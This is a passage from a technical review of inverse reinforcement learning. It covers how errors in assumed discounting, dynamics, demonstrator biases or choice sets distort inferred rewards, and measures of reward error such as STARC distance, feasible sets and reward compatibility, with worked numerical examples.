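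As before, for any reward function R that fits, R + kT and R − kT also fit, where T has no effect on the policy order in the old environment but does affect it in the new one. As k grows, the two reward functions come closer to ranking all policies in opposite orders. Condition 3 therefore fails in the new environment for every ε below 1, whatever the agent does.

Changing the distribution over starting states does not cause this problem. Skalse and Abate noted in 2023 that if two reward functions order policies the same way, or have the same optimal policies, this remains true when only the starting distribution changes.

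The review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) quotes researchers who credit IRL with guiding self-driving vehicles in unfamiliar environments. The theorem does not rule out such successes, because it allows any reward function. A reward function built from a few chosen features may be unable to represent a term like T, although the guarantee then depends on choosing the right features.

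Observing the agent in more than one environment can also help. Suppose a learner observes the commuter when her chance of making the connection is 0.75, and again when it is 0.5. If it knows β, it can infer that changing trains is worth 0.9 more than the direct train under the first timetable and 0.2 less under the second. Let m be the value of making the connection and n the value of missing it, both relative to the direct train. Then

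0.75m + 0.25n = 0.9 and 0.5m + 0.5n = −0.2,

which gives m = 2 and n = −2.4. The learner can now work out that changing trains is better whenever the chance of making the connection is above about 55 per cent.

The review cites a general result of this kind from 2022, which guarantees transfer if the environments' transition matrices are linearly independent, even when the observations do not fully identify the reward function. The environments should also differ substantially. If the two probabilities were 0.75 and 0.76, an error of 0.01 in one of the inferred gaps would change the estimate of m − n, whose true value is 4.4, by 1.

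### Agents who do not discount exponentially

All these results assume exponential discounting. Hyperbolic discounting, which often describes people better, weights a reward received after t steps by 1/(1 + kt). In their paper on non-exponential discounting, Skalse and Abate describe an agent who can buy a gym membership or go home. If she buys it, she can exercise or go home, and if she exercises, she enjoys the benefits in the next step. The rewards are −1 for buying the membership, −16 for exercising, 30 for enjoying the benefits and 0 for going home.

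With k = 1, the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. At the start, buying and exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so she prefers it to going home. Once she has the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she would rather go home. Only exponential discounting always avoids such reversals.

Her behaviour therefore depends on how she deals with her inconsistency. A *resolute* agent keeps to her original plan, so she buys the membership and exercises. A *naive* agent expects to keep to her plan but replans at each step, so she buys the membership and goes home. A *sophisticated* agent predicts that she would not exercise, so she never buys the membership. With exponential discounting, all three would behave optimally.

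Skalse and Abate define a Boltzmann version of each agent, in environments where every episode ends after a limited number of steps. They prove that the behaviour of the naive and sophisticated agents determines their Q-values up to a separate constant for each state. This ambiguity is a generalised form of potential shaping, but the corresponding change in rewards has no simple formula, so we have to calculate it backwards from the end of the episode. They do not find an exact description of the ambiguity for the resolute agent, whose choices can depend on how much time has passed.

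In the gym example, a naive agent would behave the same way under another reward function, which gives 1 for buying, −1 for exercising, and 0 for everything else.

| | Original rewards | Alternative rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Naive agent's advantage from buying | 1 | 1 |
| Naive agent's advantage from exercising | −1 | −1 |
| Advantage from exercising at γ = 0.9 | 11 | −1 |
| Best policy at γ = 0.9 | Buy and exercise | Buy and go home |

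Someone who wants the benefits of exercise but procrastinates thus behaves exactly like someone who enjoys buying memberships and dislikes exercise. Even a learner that knows the agent is naive and discounts hyperbolically cannot tell which of these two reward functions the agent has. This example doesn't need large offsetting rewards, because the hyperbolic weight of 1/2 after one step is far from 0.9.

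Skalse and Abate proved that this problem is general. If an environment has a limited number of steps and actions influence at least one later non-terminal state, every reward function has an alternative that produces the same behaviour but has different optimal policies under exponential discounting at rate γ. The only exception is when γ equals the agent's weight after one step. In the gym example that weight is 0.5, but the two reward functions have different optimal policies even at γ = 0.5, because buying is worthwhile only under the alternative rewards. Skalse and Abate also proved that for any non-exponential discounting that matters within the possible length of an episode, some environment causes the problem at every γ.

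They leave the case where the learner assumes the wrong discount function to future work, but the gym example shows that the resulting error can be severe. Suppose a Boltzmann learner assumes exponential discounting with γ = 0.9 and observes the naive agent with the original rewards. Every reward function that fits the agent's behavior makes exercising worth 1 less than going home, so the learner always recommends buying the membership and then going home. Under the original rewards, this is the worst possible policy, both with the assumed exponential discounting and with the agent's own hyperbolic discounting at the start.

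## Bounds under stronger assumptions, and experiments with biased demonstrators

The worst cases for a wrong discount rate or transition function arise only when the learner can choose any reward function, including ones with huge rewards that almost cancel. In many applications the learner has less freedom. For example, an engineer may know everything about a robot's reward function except how much its goal is worth. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied learners that infer only a few such numbers. They proved that, under certain conditions, a small error in the behavioural model causes only a small error in the inferred reward.

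### Measuring the two errors

In this setting, the reward function is fixed except for a vector of parameters θ. The demonstrator has true parameters θ* and follows a policy π*. The learner assumes a different model π̃ and picks the parameters θ̃ that make the observed actions most likely under π̃. The reward error is the squared Euclidean distance ‖θ̃ − θ*‖².

Hong and colleagues measure the model error by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For action probabilities p and q, this is

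KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) log( p(a)/q(a) ).

The divergence is zero when p and q agree, and large when the demonstrator often does something to which the model assigns a low probability. The stricter version of the measure takes the largest divergence over all states and all parameters. The more lenient version uses only the true parameters and averages over states, giving more weight to those the demonstrator visits often.

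### A small bias with a large effect

Even a model that is accurate by the stricter measure can lead to a large reward error. Suppose actions are numbers between 0 and 1, and action a earns a^θ(1 − a)^(1−θ), so a higher θ favours actions closer to 1. A learner that assumes a Boltzmann demonstrator and sees only the action 1 infers that θ is close to 1. But the demonstrator might have a θ near 0 and a habit that makes actions within a tiny interval around 1 a billion times more likely. If the interval is narrow enough, she still almost never chooses an action from it, so her policy can be arbitrarily close to the Boltzmann model.

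Hong and colleagues proved that for any process with continuous actions, any dataset and any positive model error, some demonstrator makes the squared reward error more than half the largest possible. Every action in the dataset is still that demonstrator's most likely one.

They consider this case unlikely in practice, because the habit has to affect exactly the actions that happen to be in the data. It also requires an unusual sample, because the intervals around those actions contain very little probability, so nearly all further data from the same demonstrator would look ordinary.

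### A bound from curvature

Hong and colleagues rule out such habits by assuming *strong log-concavity*. This means that log π(a | s; θ), as a function of θ, curves downwards everywhere at a rate of at least some positive number c. The expected squared reward error is then at most 2/c times the lenient measure of model error:

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · E[ KL(π*(· | s; θ*) ‖ π̃(· | s; θ*)) ].

To prove the bound with unlimited data, let L(θ) be the average of −log π̃(a | s; θ) over the demonstrator's states and actions. The learner picks θ̃ to minimise L. Since L curves upwards at a rate of at least c, moving from θ̃ to θ* raises L by at least (c/2)‖θ̃ − θ*‖².

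L(θ) is also the entropy of the demonstrator's choices plus the average divergence of π̃(· | s; θ) from her actual policy. The entropy does not depend on θ and the divergence is never negative, so L(θ*) exceeds L(θ̃) by at most the divergence at θ*, which is the model error. Combining the two inequalities gives the bound.

This argument requires log-concavity only for the learner's model, while Hong and colleagues also assume it for the demonstrator's policy. The last step of their proof mistakenly treats actions that the demonstrator chose under θ* as if she had chosen them under θ̃. With a finite sample, the learner also makes sampling errors, even if its model is correct.

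Suppose one action earns θ and another earns 0, the learner assumes a Boltzmann agent with β = 1, and θ lies between −2 and 2. The curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the first action, so it is at least 0.105. If the true θ is 1 but the demonstrator acts as if it were 1.2, she takes the first action 76.9 per cent of the time instead of 73.1 per cent. The divergence is 0.0037, so the bound guarantees that the inferred θ is within 0.26 of the true value, and the actual error is 0.2.

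If θ could be anywhere between −10 and 10, the curvature could be as low as 0.000045, and the same divergence would guarantee only that the error is below 12.7. The bound is therefore useful only if every possible agent is noisy enough for its behaviour to reveal its reward.

Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence that results when the demonstrator has the wrong discount rate or a wrong belief about the transition function. Both bounds are proportional to the size of the mistake, but the constants are large. With five actions, rewards up to 3 and discount rates of 0.98 and 0.97, their formula allows a divergence of 500. The formula implies that the divergence vanishes as the two rates converge, but it is too loose to be of much use for any particular gap between them.

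### Experiments with one unknown number

The experiments are more encouraging than these constants. In three simulated 8-by-4 grids, an agent could stop at a waypoint worth 1 or take a longer route past lava to a goal worth 3. It moved in an unintended direction 30 per cent of the time. The learner knew everything except the goal's reward, which it chose from 64 values between 1 and 4. Hong and colleagues gave the demonstrator one of two biases and gradually increased it. A demonstrator who underestimated the chance of slipping was too keen on the goal, and one who discounted the future too heavily settled for the waypoint. In both cases the reward error grew less than proportionally with the divergence, and no small divergence produced a large error.

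They found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The unknown number was the pad's horizontal position, and each dataset contained 10,000 observations. One simulated demonstrator misjudged how strongly the engines accelerate the craft, and another had not finished learning to play.

A demonstrator who is still learning may become easier to interpret over time. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026) studies one who repeatedly chooses between options while finding out how good they are. It reports that wrong assumptions about her initial beliefs cause the largest errors early on, and that these errors generally shrink as observations accumulate. An error in the assumed choice rule, however, distorts the inference even when the observer knows her exact choice probabilities.

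Hong and colleagues also collected Lunar Lander games from ten people and trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The learner started with a model that treated the players as near-optimal, and the researchers gradually mixed in the imitation policy. As the model improved, the error in the landing pad's inferred position fell.

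This is good evidence that better models can help, but the test favoured that result. Mixing in the correct policy reduces every error in the model at once, whereas researchers who correct one bias may leave another that it used to offset, which could make the inferred reward worse. Every experiment also had only one unknown number, which left little room for different reward functions to explain the same behaviour.

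### Testing the objections

Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues measure reward error by Euclidean distance, assume that a single reward function fits the data best, and leave strong log-concavity mostly unexamined. These objections are decisive if the learner can choose any table of rewards, but each has at least a partial answer when the reward function has only a few well-chosen parameters.

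Euclidean distance misleads because scaling and shaping can change it without changing the policy order. Neither is possible in the grids, because the waypoint's reward is fixed and only the goal's varies. More generally, if the reward function is a weighted sum of fixed features with weights θ, a small error in θ changes the canonical form only slightly. This guarantees a small STARC distance if the canonical form's norm has a known positive lower bound. Without that bound, even a slight bias could reverse the policy order.

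The assumption of a unique best fit largely follows from log-concavity, because a function that curves downwards everywhere has at most one maximum. Both assumptions fail if the parameters can change without changing behaviour. This is always possible with a full table of rewards, because of potential shaping, and it can happen with a short list of parameters too. Suppose the learner has to infer the commuter's reward for missing her connection and a bonus that applies to every action on the platform. Raising the first by 0.9 and lowering the second by 1 is potential shaping, so no amount of data can separate them. If the learner already knows one of them, it can infer the other.

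Log-concavity can also fail for other reasons. Hong and colleagues describe a 3-by-3 grid in which moving up from the centre is worth θ or 10 − θ, whichever is larger. Moving up is the best action when θ is at most 4 or at least 6, but not in between. The probability of moving up falls and then rises as θ increases, which cannot happen with a log-concave function.

However, the proof requires only that the average L be curved, and for a causal-entropy learner with a weighted sum of features we can show when it is. Take α = 1. The log-probability of an action is its soft Q-value minus the soft value of the state. When we add these up along the demonstrator's path, with discounting, the values of later states cancel, as they do in potential shaping. On average, what remains is

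(the demonstrator's expected return under θ) − (the soft value of the starting state under θ).

The first term is linear in θ. The second is the maximum of return plus entropy over all policies, which is convex because it is a maximum of linear functions of θ. L is therefore convex however biased the demonstrator is.

The remaining condition is that L is nowhere flat. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* studies the same curvature for episodes of fixed length, and attributes the flat directions to potential shaping and to rewards in states that the agent cannot reach. If the parameters are bounded and exclude these directions, L has a minimum curvature and the bound holds. The paper also extends its guarantees to demonstrators who do not fit the assumed model, for example because the learner uses the wrong α. The added error is proportional to how suboptimal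 the demonstrator is.

A Boltzmann learner has no such general guarantee, because its Q-values come from a different formula and the values do not cancel. The argument also does not cover Lunar Lander, where the pad's position is not a weight on a fixed feature.

A fixed parameterisation also requires accurate prior knowledge about the reward, because the bound assumes that some θ* gives the true reward function. If the engineer fixes the waypoint's reward at 1 when it is really 2, the learner can infer the wrong value for the goal even with a perfect behavioural model.

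### Demonstrations from a different environment

*Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2020) bounds how much a learner loses when its environment responds to actions differently from the expert's, as when a car learns from a driver whose own car handles differently. The bound assumes that rewards depend only on the state. The learner uses a causal-entropy algorithm to find a policy that visits each state as often as the expert did, and then follows that policy in its own environment.

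They compare its return with what it would have earned from demonstrations in its own environment. Let d be the largest difference between the two transition functions for any state and action, adding up the absolute differences in probability over next states. The loss is at most

γ · max|R| · d/(1 − γ)².

If the learner visits every state as often as the expert did, it gets the same return as the expert. The loss is therefore the difference between the best possible returns in the two environments, which is small if the environments are similar.

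This is consistent with the theorem that even a tiny error in the transition function can lead to a very wrong reward function. Viano and colleagues evaluate the learner's policy in one environment, so a strange reward function does no harm if it leads the learner to visit the right states there.

The bound also requires that some policy can match the expert's visits. An expert in a reliable environment might always reach the goal, while the learner's best action reaches it only 90 per cent of the time, so no policy can match. Viano and colleagues give a test for whether a match exists, but it doesn't exclude this case because it allows solutions in which an action has a probability above 1.

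Matching the expert may be undesirable even when it is possible. Suppose the learner can choose between a good state that earns 1 per step for ever and a bad one that earns −1. In the expert's environment, trying for the good state leads to the bad one 10 per cent of the time, but in the learner's it always succeeds. A standard learner matches how often the expert reached each state, so it chooses the bad state 10 per cent of the time. With γ = 0.9, its expected return is 7.2 instead of 9.

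Viano and colleagues avoid this by training the learner against an imaginary opponent. At each step, the opponent takes control with probability 1 − α and makes the worst available move. (This α is unrelated to the weight on entropy.) The algorithm repeatedly adjusts the reward function so that the learner and opponent together visit each state as often as the expert does, then retrains both. In the example, an opponent that takes control 10 per cent of the time accounts for all the failures, so the learner always chooses the good state and loses nothing.

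They describe their bound on the standard learner's loss as tight. In this example the loss is indeed proportional to d, but it is 1.8, only a tenth of the 18 that the bound allows. Their general bound for the robust algorithm is even weaker, allowing a loss of 38 here, so the argument for that algorithm depends on examples and experiments.

The experiments varied the chance that a move would send the agent to a random state, from 0 to 20 per cent for the expert and from 0 to 10 per cent for the learner. They used four grids with simple rewards and one with rewards that depended on nearby coloured objects. The standard learner did worse as the expert's environment became noisier, while the robust learner often performed nearly as well as an agent that knew the true rewards. When the expert's environment had little noise, the robust learner sometimes did slightly worse than the standard one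 because it was too cautious. The main comparisons used whichever α had performed best, but someone who doesn't know the expert's environment would have to guess α.

*When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins* (2026) uses a similar idea for imitation from recorded data. Its method chooses the task description with the smallest worst-case imitation error over all transition functions within a set distance of the original.

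### Demonstrators with systematic biases

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) tested a wider range of biases by changing parts of the equation that defines optimal Q-values. Their simulated people were too optimistic, overestimated their control over events, felt losses more strongly than gains, planned only a few steps ahead, or cared mostly about the best moment of an experience. The researchers generated 20 random decision processes with 10 states and 2 actions, and gave the learner 64 possible reward functions. They scored the learner by its log loss, the negative log of the probability it assigned to the true reward function.

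A learner that ignored the behaviour and treated all 64 candidate reward functions as equally likely would have a log loss of log 64, or about 4.16. Learners that treated a biased person as a Boltzmann agent with β = 10 could have a higher loss than this. For example, a person who plans only a few steps ahead may walk to a small reward because she hasn't noticed a larger one further away. The learner infers that the larger reward is not worth much more to her.

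In many cases, a learner that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength did much better than one that assumed a Boltzmann agent. The same was true when the person planned a fixed number of steps ahead and the learner assumed she discounted the future too heavily, or the reverse. These results support the hope that better models of people improve inference, even if those models are still wrong.

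When the learner knew the bias exactly, most types of biased behaviour could be more informative than optimal behaviour. In a driving simulation with four possible reward functions, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged the same way under all of them. Drivers who planned three or five steps ahead sometimes left the road to overtake, but only if their reward function put enough weight on speed.

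| Steps planned ahead | Log loss | Cosine similarity to true weights | Normalised return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

The last two columns come from a second learning algorithm. With three steps, it inferred the weights almost perfectly, but the resulting behaviour earned slightly less reward than with five. A more accurate reward function therefore did not always lead to better behaviour.

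Log loss has a related weakness as a measure of harm, because it penalises a learner for uncertainty between reward functions that rank all policies identically. Chan and colleagues prove that a Boltzmann agent can be arbitrarily more informative than an optimal one, but their example has two actions and reward functions that differ only in scale. In that example, the extra information doesn't change how policies are ranked, although they show that such information can matter in a new environment.

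Another approach avoids choosing a behavioural model. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a neural network on behaviour paired with known rewards to predict rewards directly from behaviour. They prove that with enough data this gives the best possible predictions, and in simulated robotics tasks it worked even with demonstrations that were far from optimal. But the method needs known rewards for training, and people must behave the same way in training and in use.

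### Wrong assumptions about the available options

A learner can also be wrong about which options a person was choosing from. If she buys an expensive packet of peanuts because she didn't notice the cheap one, a learner that thinks she saw both may infer that she likes paying more. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) simulated this kind of error in four 20-by-20 grids containing lava and a goal. The simulated person picked the best route from her own list, and the learner interpreted her choice using a different list. They ran 24 trials for each type of error and measured regret relative to a learner with the correct list.

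| Did the person's list include the best route? | Error in the learner's list | Mean regret | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Omits some of her routes | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| Yes | Adds routes she lacked | −0.04 | 0.49 |
| Yes | Both | −0.001 | 0.60 |
| No | Adds routes she lacked | 0.23 | 0.64 |
| No | Both | 2.06 | 6.38 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so most errors did not change what the learner did. The mean in the last row is high because of a few trials with very high regret, the worst at 24.7, and it is a rough estimate because there were only 24 trials. Regret is this high when the person's choice is the worst route on the learner's list. She may have chosen the lesser of two bad routes, but the learner assumes she rejected many better ones and infers that she likes lava and long journeys.

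The first two rows are exact opposites because exchanging the person's list with the learner's reverses the sign of the regret if she would choose the same route from either list. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret is therefore zero if both arrangements are equally likely.

They suggest that learners should err on the side of assuming too many options, since this makes the worst type of error less likely. But in their fifth grid, one extra option led to a regret of 0.67. The person considered only routes that ended at the goal, because she took "goal" to mean the end of the task, while the learner's list also included a route that avoided the lava and never reached the goal.

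## Average-case and use-specific measures of reward error

ε-robustness fails if even one pair of reward functions is bad, and STARC distance protects against bad choices between any two policies. Both standards can be stricter than a user needs, because some reward functions are much more likely than others and the user may want the inferred reward function for only one purpose.

### Putting a probability on the true reward function

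Suppose a Boltzmann agent with β = 1 chooses between two actions with rewards (x, −x), and a bias lowers her probability of taking the first action by one percentage point. A learner that doesn't know about the bias infers the wrong order of the two rewards whenever x is between 0 and about 0.02, so the learner's model is not ε-robust to this agent for any ε below 1.

If x is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1, this happens to only one agent in 100. Those agents also lose little by taking the wrong action. Their loss is 2x per step, or 0.0002 when averaged over all agents, compared with an average gap of 1 between the better and the worse action.

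These figures depend on the distribution of x. If x were always between −0.02 and 0.02, the same bias would reverse the order for half of all agents.

Skalse and Abate's high-probability guarantee for P-robustness also has a graded version. Suppose the true reward function R* is in some set with probability at least 1 − δ, and f is ε-robust to g on that set. If R* is in the set, condition 2 ensures that some member fits the agent's behaviour, and condition 1 ensures that every such member is within ε of R*. So the error exceeds ε with probability at most δ.

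The argument assumes that the learner returns a member of the set whenever one fits the behaviour. If the set contains only sparse reward functions, for example, the learner must prefer any sparse explanation to every non-sparse one. It isn't enough for the true reward function to be sparse, because when the learner has the wrong discount rate, every true reward function has another that fits the behaviour but is far from the true one at the agent's own rate. A learner without the right preference might return that one instead.

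An algorithm's preference among reward functions that explain the same policy does not always guarantee a small error by itself. If a model gives the same policy to two reward functions at distance D, any answer is at least D/2 from one of them. Skalse and Abate conclude that their negative results would change little if they accounted for these preferences. But this argument only covers agents who follow the learner's model. An algorithm that returns log π(a | s) for a causal-entropy agent recovers the agent's ordering of policies even when it assumes the wrong discount rate, so its preferences can matter a great deal for the agent it actually observes.

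### What restricting the reward functions can achieve

In their longer 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate proved that restricting the reward functions makes less difference than we might expect. Suppose that f meets condition 3 for all reward functions and is P-robust to g on a smaller set. Then g behaves on that set like some agent to which f is P-robust for all reward functions. One such agent follows g on the smaller set and f everywhere else.

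Restricting the set of reward functions therefore means that errors occurring only outside the set no longer matter, but errors inside it are no more tolerable than before. For a Boltzmann learner to infer the right policy order for every reward function in the set, the agent must still act on each one like a Boltzmann agent with some value of β. In the graded version of the theorem, the error limit likewise stays at ε for Boltzmann and causal-entropy learners under STARC, but it can double for models that fail to distinguish reward functions up to ε apart.

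Conversely, the theorem states that if f is robust to g in general, then f is robust to g on any smaller set where the two models differ, but the proof omits condition 2. Suppose the only permitted rewards are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the learner assumes β = 1, and the agent has β = 2. The agent takes her preferred action 88 per cent of the time, but the learner's model predicts 73 per cent under either reward, so neither reward fits. A learner that picks the closest fit still orders the actions correctly, but the definition doesn't cover this case.

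Restrictions can help with a wrong discount rate if they rule out potential shaping, as in Skalse and Abate's example where only one step can earn a reward.

In a similar example, the commuter can go to the station or stay at home. Her only reward is r, which she gets for the step from the station to the office, whatever action she takes there. With a discount rate of 0.9, going to the station is worth 0.9r. A learner that assumes a rate of 0.8 infers a reward of 1.125r, because 0.8 × 1.125 = 0.9. This differs from the true reward only in scale, so it still ranks the policies correctly.

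Now suppose she has to choose between two routes to the station. The slow route takes two steps and always gets her there. The fast route takes one step, but 15 per cent of the time she never arrives.

| Discount rate | Value of slow route | Value of fast route |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (agent) | 0.81r | 0.765r |
| 0.8 (learner) | 0.64r | 0.68r |

If r is positive, she prefers the slow route. The only reward that explains this preference at a discount rate of 0.8 is −1.125r, so the learner concludes that she dislikes getting to the office, and it reverses the order of the policies. Ruling out potential shaping therefore doesn't guarantee robustness, as Skalse and Abate warn, but it does help when the error in the discount rate is small. If the learner assumed any rate above 0.85, it would infer the right order here.

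### Estimating every reward function that fits

We can also relax the standard by not requiring a single accurate reward function. Metelli and colleagues estimate the *feasible set*, which contains every reward function under which the demonstrator's policy is optimal, and postpone choosing among them. They consider decision processes that last H steps without discounting, with all rewards between −1 and 1.

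The learner has to estimate the transition function and the demonstrator's policy from samples, so its estimate 𝓑 of the feasible set differs from the true set 𝓐. Metelli and colleagues measure the error by the Hausdorff distance. For each reward function in one set, we find the nearest one in the other set, and then take the largest of these distances in either direction:

max{ sup over r in 𝓐 of inf over r' in 𝓑 of d(r, r'), sup over r' in 𝓑 of inf over r in 𝓐 of d(r, r') }.

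Here d(r, r') is the largest difference between the two rewards for any state, action and time.

If the learner knows which actions the demonstrator takes, the Hausdorff distance is at most 2ρ/(1 + ρ). Here ρ is the largest value, over all states, actions and times, of the total absolute error in the next-state probabilities multiplied by the number of steps remaining. With 10 steps and a total error of at most 0.01 for each state, action and time, ρ is at most 0.1 and the distance is at most about 0.18.

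So a small error in the transition function causes only a small error in the feasible set, even though it can lead to a reversed policy order under STARC. The two results are compatible because a small Hausdorff distance guarantees only that some reward function in the estimated set is close to the true one, and the learner might choose another. Two tiny rewards with opposite signs are also close under this distance.

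Restricting the reward functions can make this measure less stable. Metelli and colleagues give an example in which rewards depend only on the state. In a simple version, a demonstrator chooses between a fair coin toss and a gamble, each of which can lead to state s₊ or s₋. She chooses the gamble, which leads to s₊ with probability 0.501, so the reward for s₊ must be at least as high as the reward for s₋. A learner that estimates the probability as 0.499 concludes the opposite. Rewards of 1 for s₊ and −1 for s₋ are in the true set, but the nearest member of the estimated set gives 0 to both, so the Hausdorff distance is at least 1. Without the restriction, a small extra reward for choosing the gamble would offset the estimation error. Requiring rewards to stay the same over time, or requiring a minimum gap between optimal and suboptimal actions, can cause similar jumps in the distance.

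Metelli and colleagues also proved that the number of samples needed to estimate the feasible set to within ε, with probability 1 − δ, is at least of the order

H³|S||A| · (|S| + log(1/δ))/ε².

A simple algorithm that samples every state and action equally often achieves this up to logarithmic factors. The number of samples grows with the square of the number of states, so the method is practical only for small problems.

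### Grading a reward function by the demonstrator's loss

If reward functions are judged only by whether they belong to the feasible set, all those outside it count as equally wrong. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) gives the example of someone who chooses a muffin over a cake or a soup. One reward function assigns 0.99 to the muffin, 1 to the cake and 0 to the soup. Another assigns 1 to the cake and 0 to both the muffin and the soup. Both are outside the feasible set because neither makes the muffin optimal, but the first almost explains the choice, since it values the muffin only 0.01 less than the cake.

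They grade a reward function r by how much the demonstrator would lose under it:

C(r) = (the highest return that any policy earns under r) − (the demonstrator's return under r).

The two reward functions score 0.01 and 1. A lower score means r is more compatible with the demonstrations, and the feasible set contains exactly the reward functions that score 0.

The definition also allows for a suboptimal demonstrator. If we know that her loss under the true reward function is between L and U, the score is the distance from her loss under r to that interval. If we are unsure of L and U, we can widen the interval or accept higher scores.

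An algorithm takes one reward function and a threshold and reports whether the score is below the threshold, so it no longer has to describe an infinite set.

This also makes the problem much easier in large environments. Lazzati and colleagues describe a one-step process with many states and two actions, where the first action always earns θ, a number between −1 and 1, and the second always earns 0. If an optimal demonstrator takes the first action in every state, θ can be anything from 0 to 1, but if she takes the second action in just one state, θ must be 0. An algorithm that estimates the feasible set must therefore check every state. But if there are a million equally likely states, what she does in one of them changes C(r) by at most one millionth.

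The CATY-IRL algorithm estimates the demonstrator's return under r by averaging the rewards in her demonstrations. To estimate the highest possible return, it explores the environment and then plans with r. With enough data, the estimated scores of all reward functions are within ε of the correct values with probability at least 1 − δ. The table gives upper bounds on the amount of data needed, omitting constants and most logarithmic factors.

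| Environment | Demonstrations | Exploration episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Any finite process | H³\|S\|\|A\| · log(1/δ)/ε² | H³\|S\|\|A\| · (\|S\| + log(1/δ))/ε² |
| Rewards and transitions linear in d known features | H³d · log(1/δ)/ε² | H⁵d · (d + log(1/δ))/ε² |

The number of states doesn't appear in the second row, so the method can handle very large or even continuous state spaces. By contrast, estimating the feasible set requires observing the demonstrator in every state, even in the example with a million states and only one feature. The bounds are the same for optimal and suboptimal demonstrators. Lazzati and colleagues did not test the algorithm in experiments.

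The learner can't always explore. If the data never show what happens after some action, that action might lead somewhere better than anything the demonstrator reached, so no amount of such data determines C(r). In that case, Lazzati and colleagues estimate the lowest and highest scores consistent with the data. *Offline Inverse RL* (2024), by the same researchers, similarly estimates one set inside the feasible set and another that contains it.

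### What a low score leaves undetermined

A low score doesn't make a reward function safe to optimise. The rewards of 0.99, 1 and 0 score only 0.01, but an optimiser would choose the cake. If the true rewards are 1, 0 and 0, no choice could be worse. The STARC distance from those true rewards is 0.50, which indicates the danger more clearly.

A reward function that is zero everywhere gets a perfect score for an optimal demonstrator, because every policy is optimal under it. Scaling rewards down can also improve the score. Dividing the rewards of 0, 1 and 0 by 1,000 lowers their score from 1 to 0.001, which is better than the score of the reward function that nearly explains the choice.

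Lazzati and colleagues also consider dividing the demonstrator's return by the highest return, for rewards that are never negative. This removes the effect of scale, but adding a constant now changes the score. For example, adding 99 to each of the rewards 0, 1 and 0 raises the ratio from 0 to 0.99. We could instead divide C(r) by the difference between the best and worst returns under r. This removes the effects of both scale and added constants, but the score is undefined when all policies are equally good.

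More data about the same demonstrator can't supply the missing information. Lazzati and colleagues proved that no algorithm can always find a single reward function that predicts the true return of every policy, even if it knows the environment and the demonstrator's policy exactly. Suppose another policy visits none of the states that the demonstrator visits. Its true return could be 0 or H without affecting whether the demonstrator's policy is optimal, so any single estimate of that return could be wrong by at least H/2.

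Some earlier guarantees seem to contradict this. They rely on the fact that we can write any feasible reward function as

r_h(s, a) = V_h(s) − E[V_{h+1}(S')] − A_h(s, a),

where h is the time step, V is the value of each state to the demonstrator, and A is how much worse an action is than the ones she takes. A is zero for the actions she takes and can't be negative for the others. *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) measures error by comparing the true and estimated reward functions that have the same V and A. This is stricter than the Hausdorff distance, which can match a reward function with any member of the other set. But it gives a single accurate reward function only to someone who already knows the true V and A, and the demonstrations don't reveal them.

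Lazzati and colleagues give a condition under which a reward function r is safe to optimise. If every nearly optimal policy under r visits each state and takes each action about as often as the demonstrator does, then every such policy also earns about as much true reward as the demonstrator. This is enough for imitation but gives no information about how to rank policies that behave differently from the demonstrator.

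### Low training error and high regret

Sometimes a developer has examples labelled with true rewards and can measure a learned reward function's average error on them. Let e be the average absolute error per step. Suppose that no policy takes any step more than K times as often as the step appears in the data, where we discount later steps and scale the frequencies to add up to 1. The learned and true returns of any policy then differ by at most Ke/(1 − γ). Choosing the best policy according to the learned rewards therefore loses at most

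2Ke/(1 − γ).

If the data cover every possible step, a small enough error guarantees low regret. But K can be very large when some steps are rare.

Suppose the true rewards for three actions are (1, 0, 0), and the actions make up 50, 49.9 and 0.1 per cent of the data. A learned reward function of (1, 0, 1.1) has an average error of 0.0011. Among pairs drawn from the same data whose true rewards differ, it ranks the better action higher 99.8 per cent of the time. But it ranks the third action highest overall, so optimising it yields a true reward of 0 instead of 1. Ruling out this mistake requires an average error below 0.001.

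Measuring such a small error is also difficult. A random sample of 1,000 examples has a 37 per cent chance of omitting the third action. The measured error can then be zero whatever reward was learned for that action.

Developers of language models often reduce this risk by penalising the model for moving away from its initial behaviour. The penalty limits the effect of moderate errors on rare actions, but not of large ones. The optimal policy under the penalty is proportional to π₀(a) · exp(R(a)/λ), where π₀ is the initial policy and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the initial policy takes the three actions as often as they appear in the data, and λ = 0.1. With learned rewards of (1, 0, 1.1), the trained policy takes the third action only 0.5 per cent of the time. If the learned reward for that action is 2 instead, the trained policy takes it 98 per cent of the time, even though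 the average error is only 0.002.

Random errors can also do harm when the data has no gaps. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) describes a learned reward as the true reward plus independent noise. Selecting for high scores therefore also selects for positive noise. If the true reward and the noise each follow a standard normal distribution, an answer that scores 1 has an expected true reward of 0.5, and one that scores 4 has an expected true reward of 2. Stronger selection for high scores makes the selected scores overstate the true reward by more, even though the reward model's average error stays the same. The paper reports experiments in which accuracy alone did not reliably predict this kind of overoptimisation.

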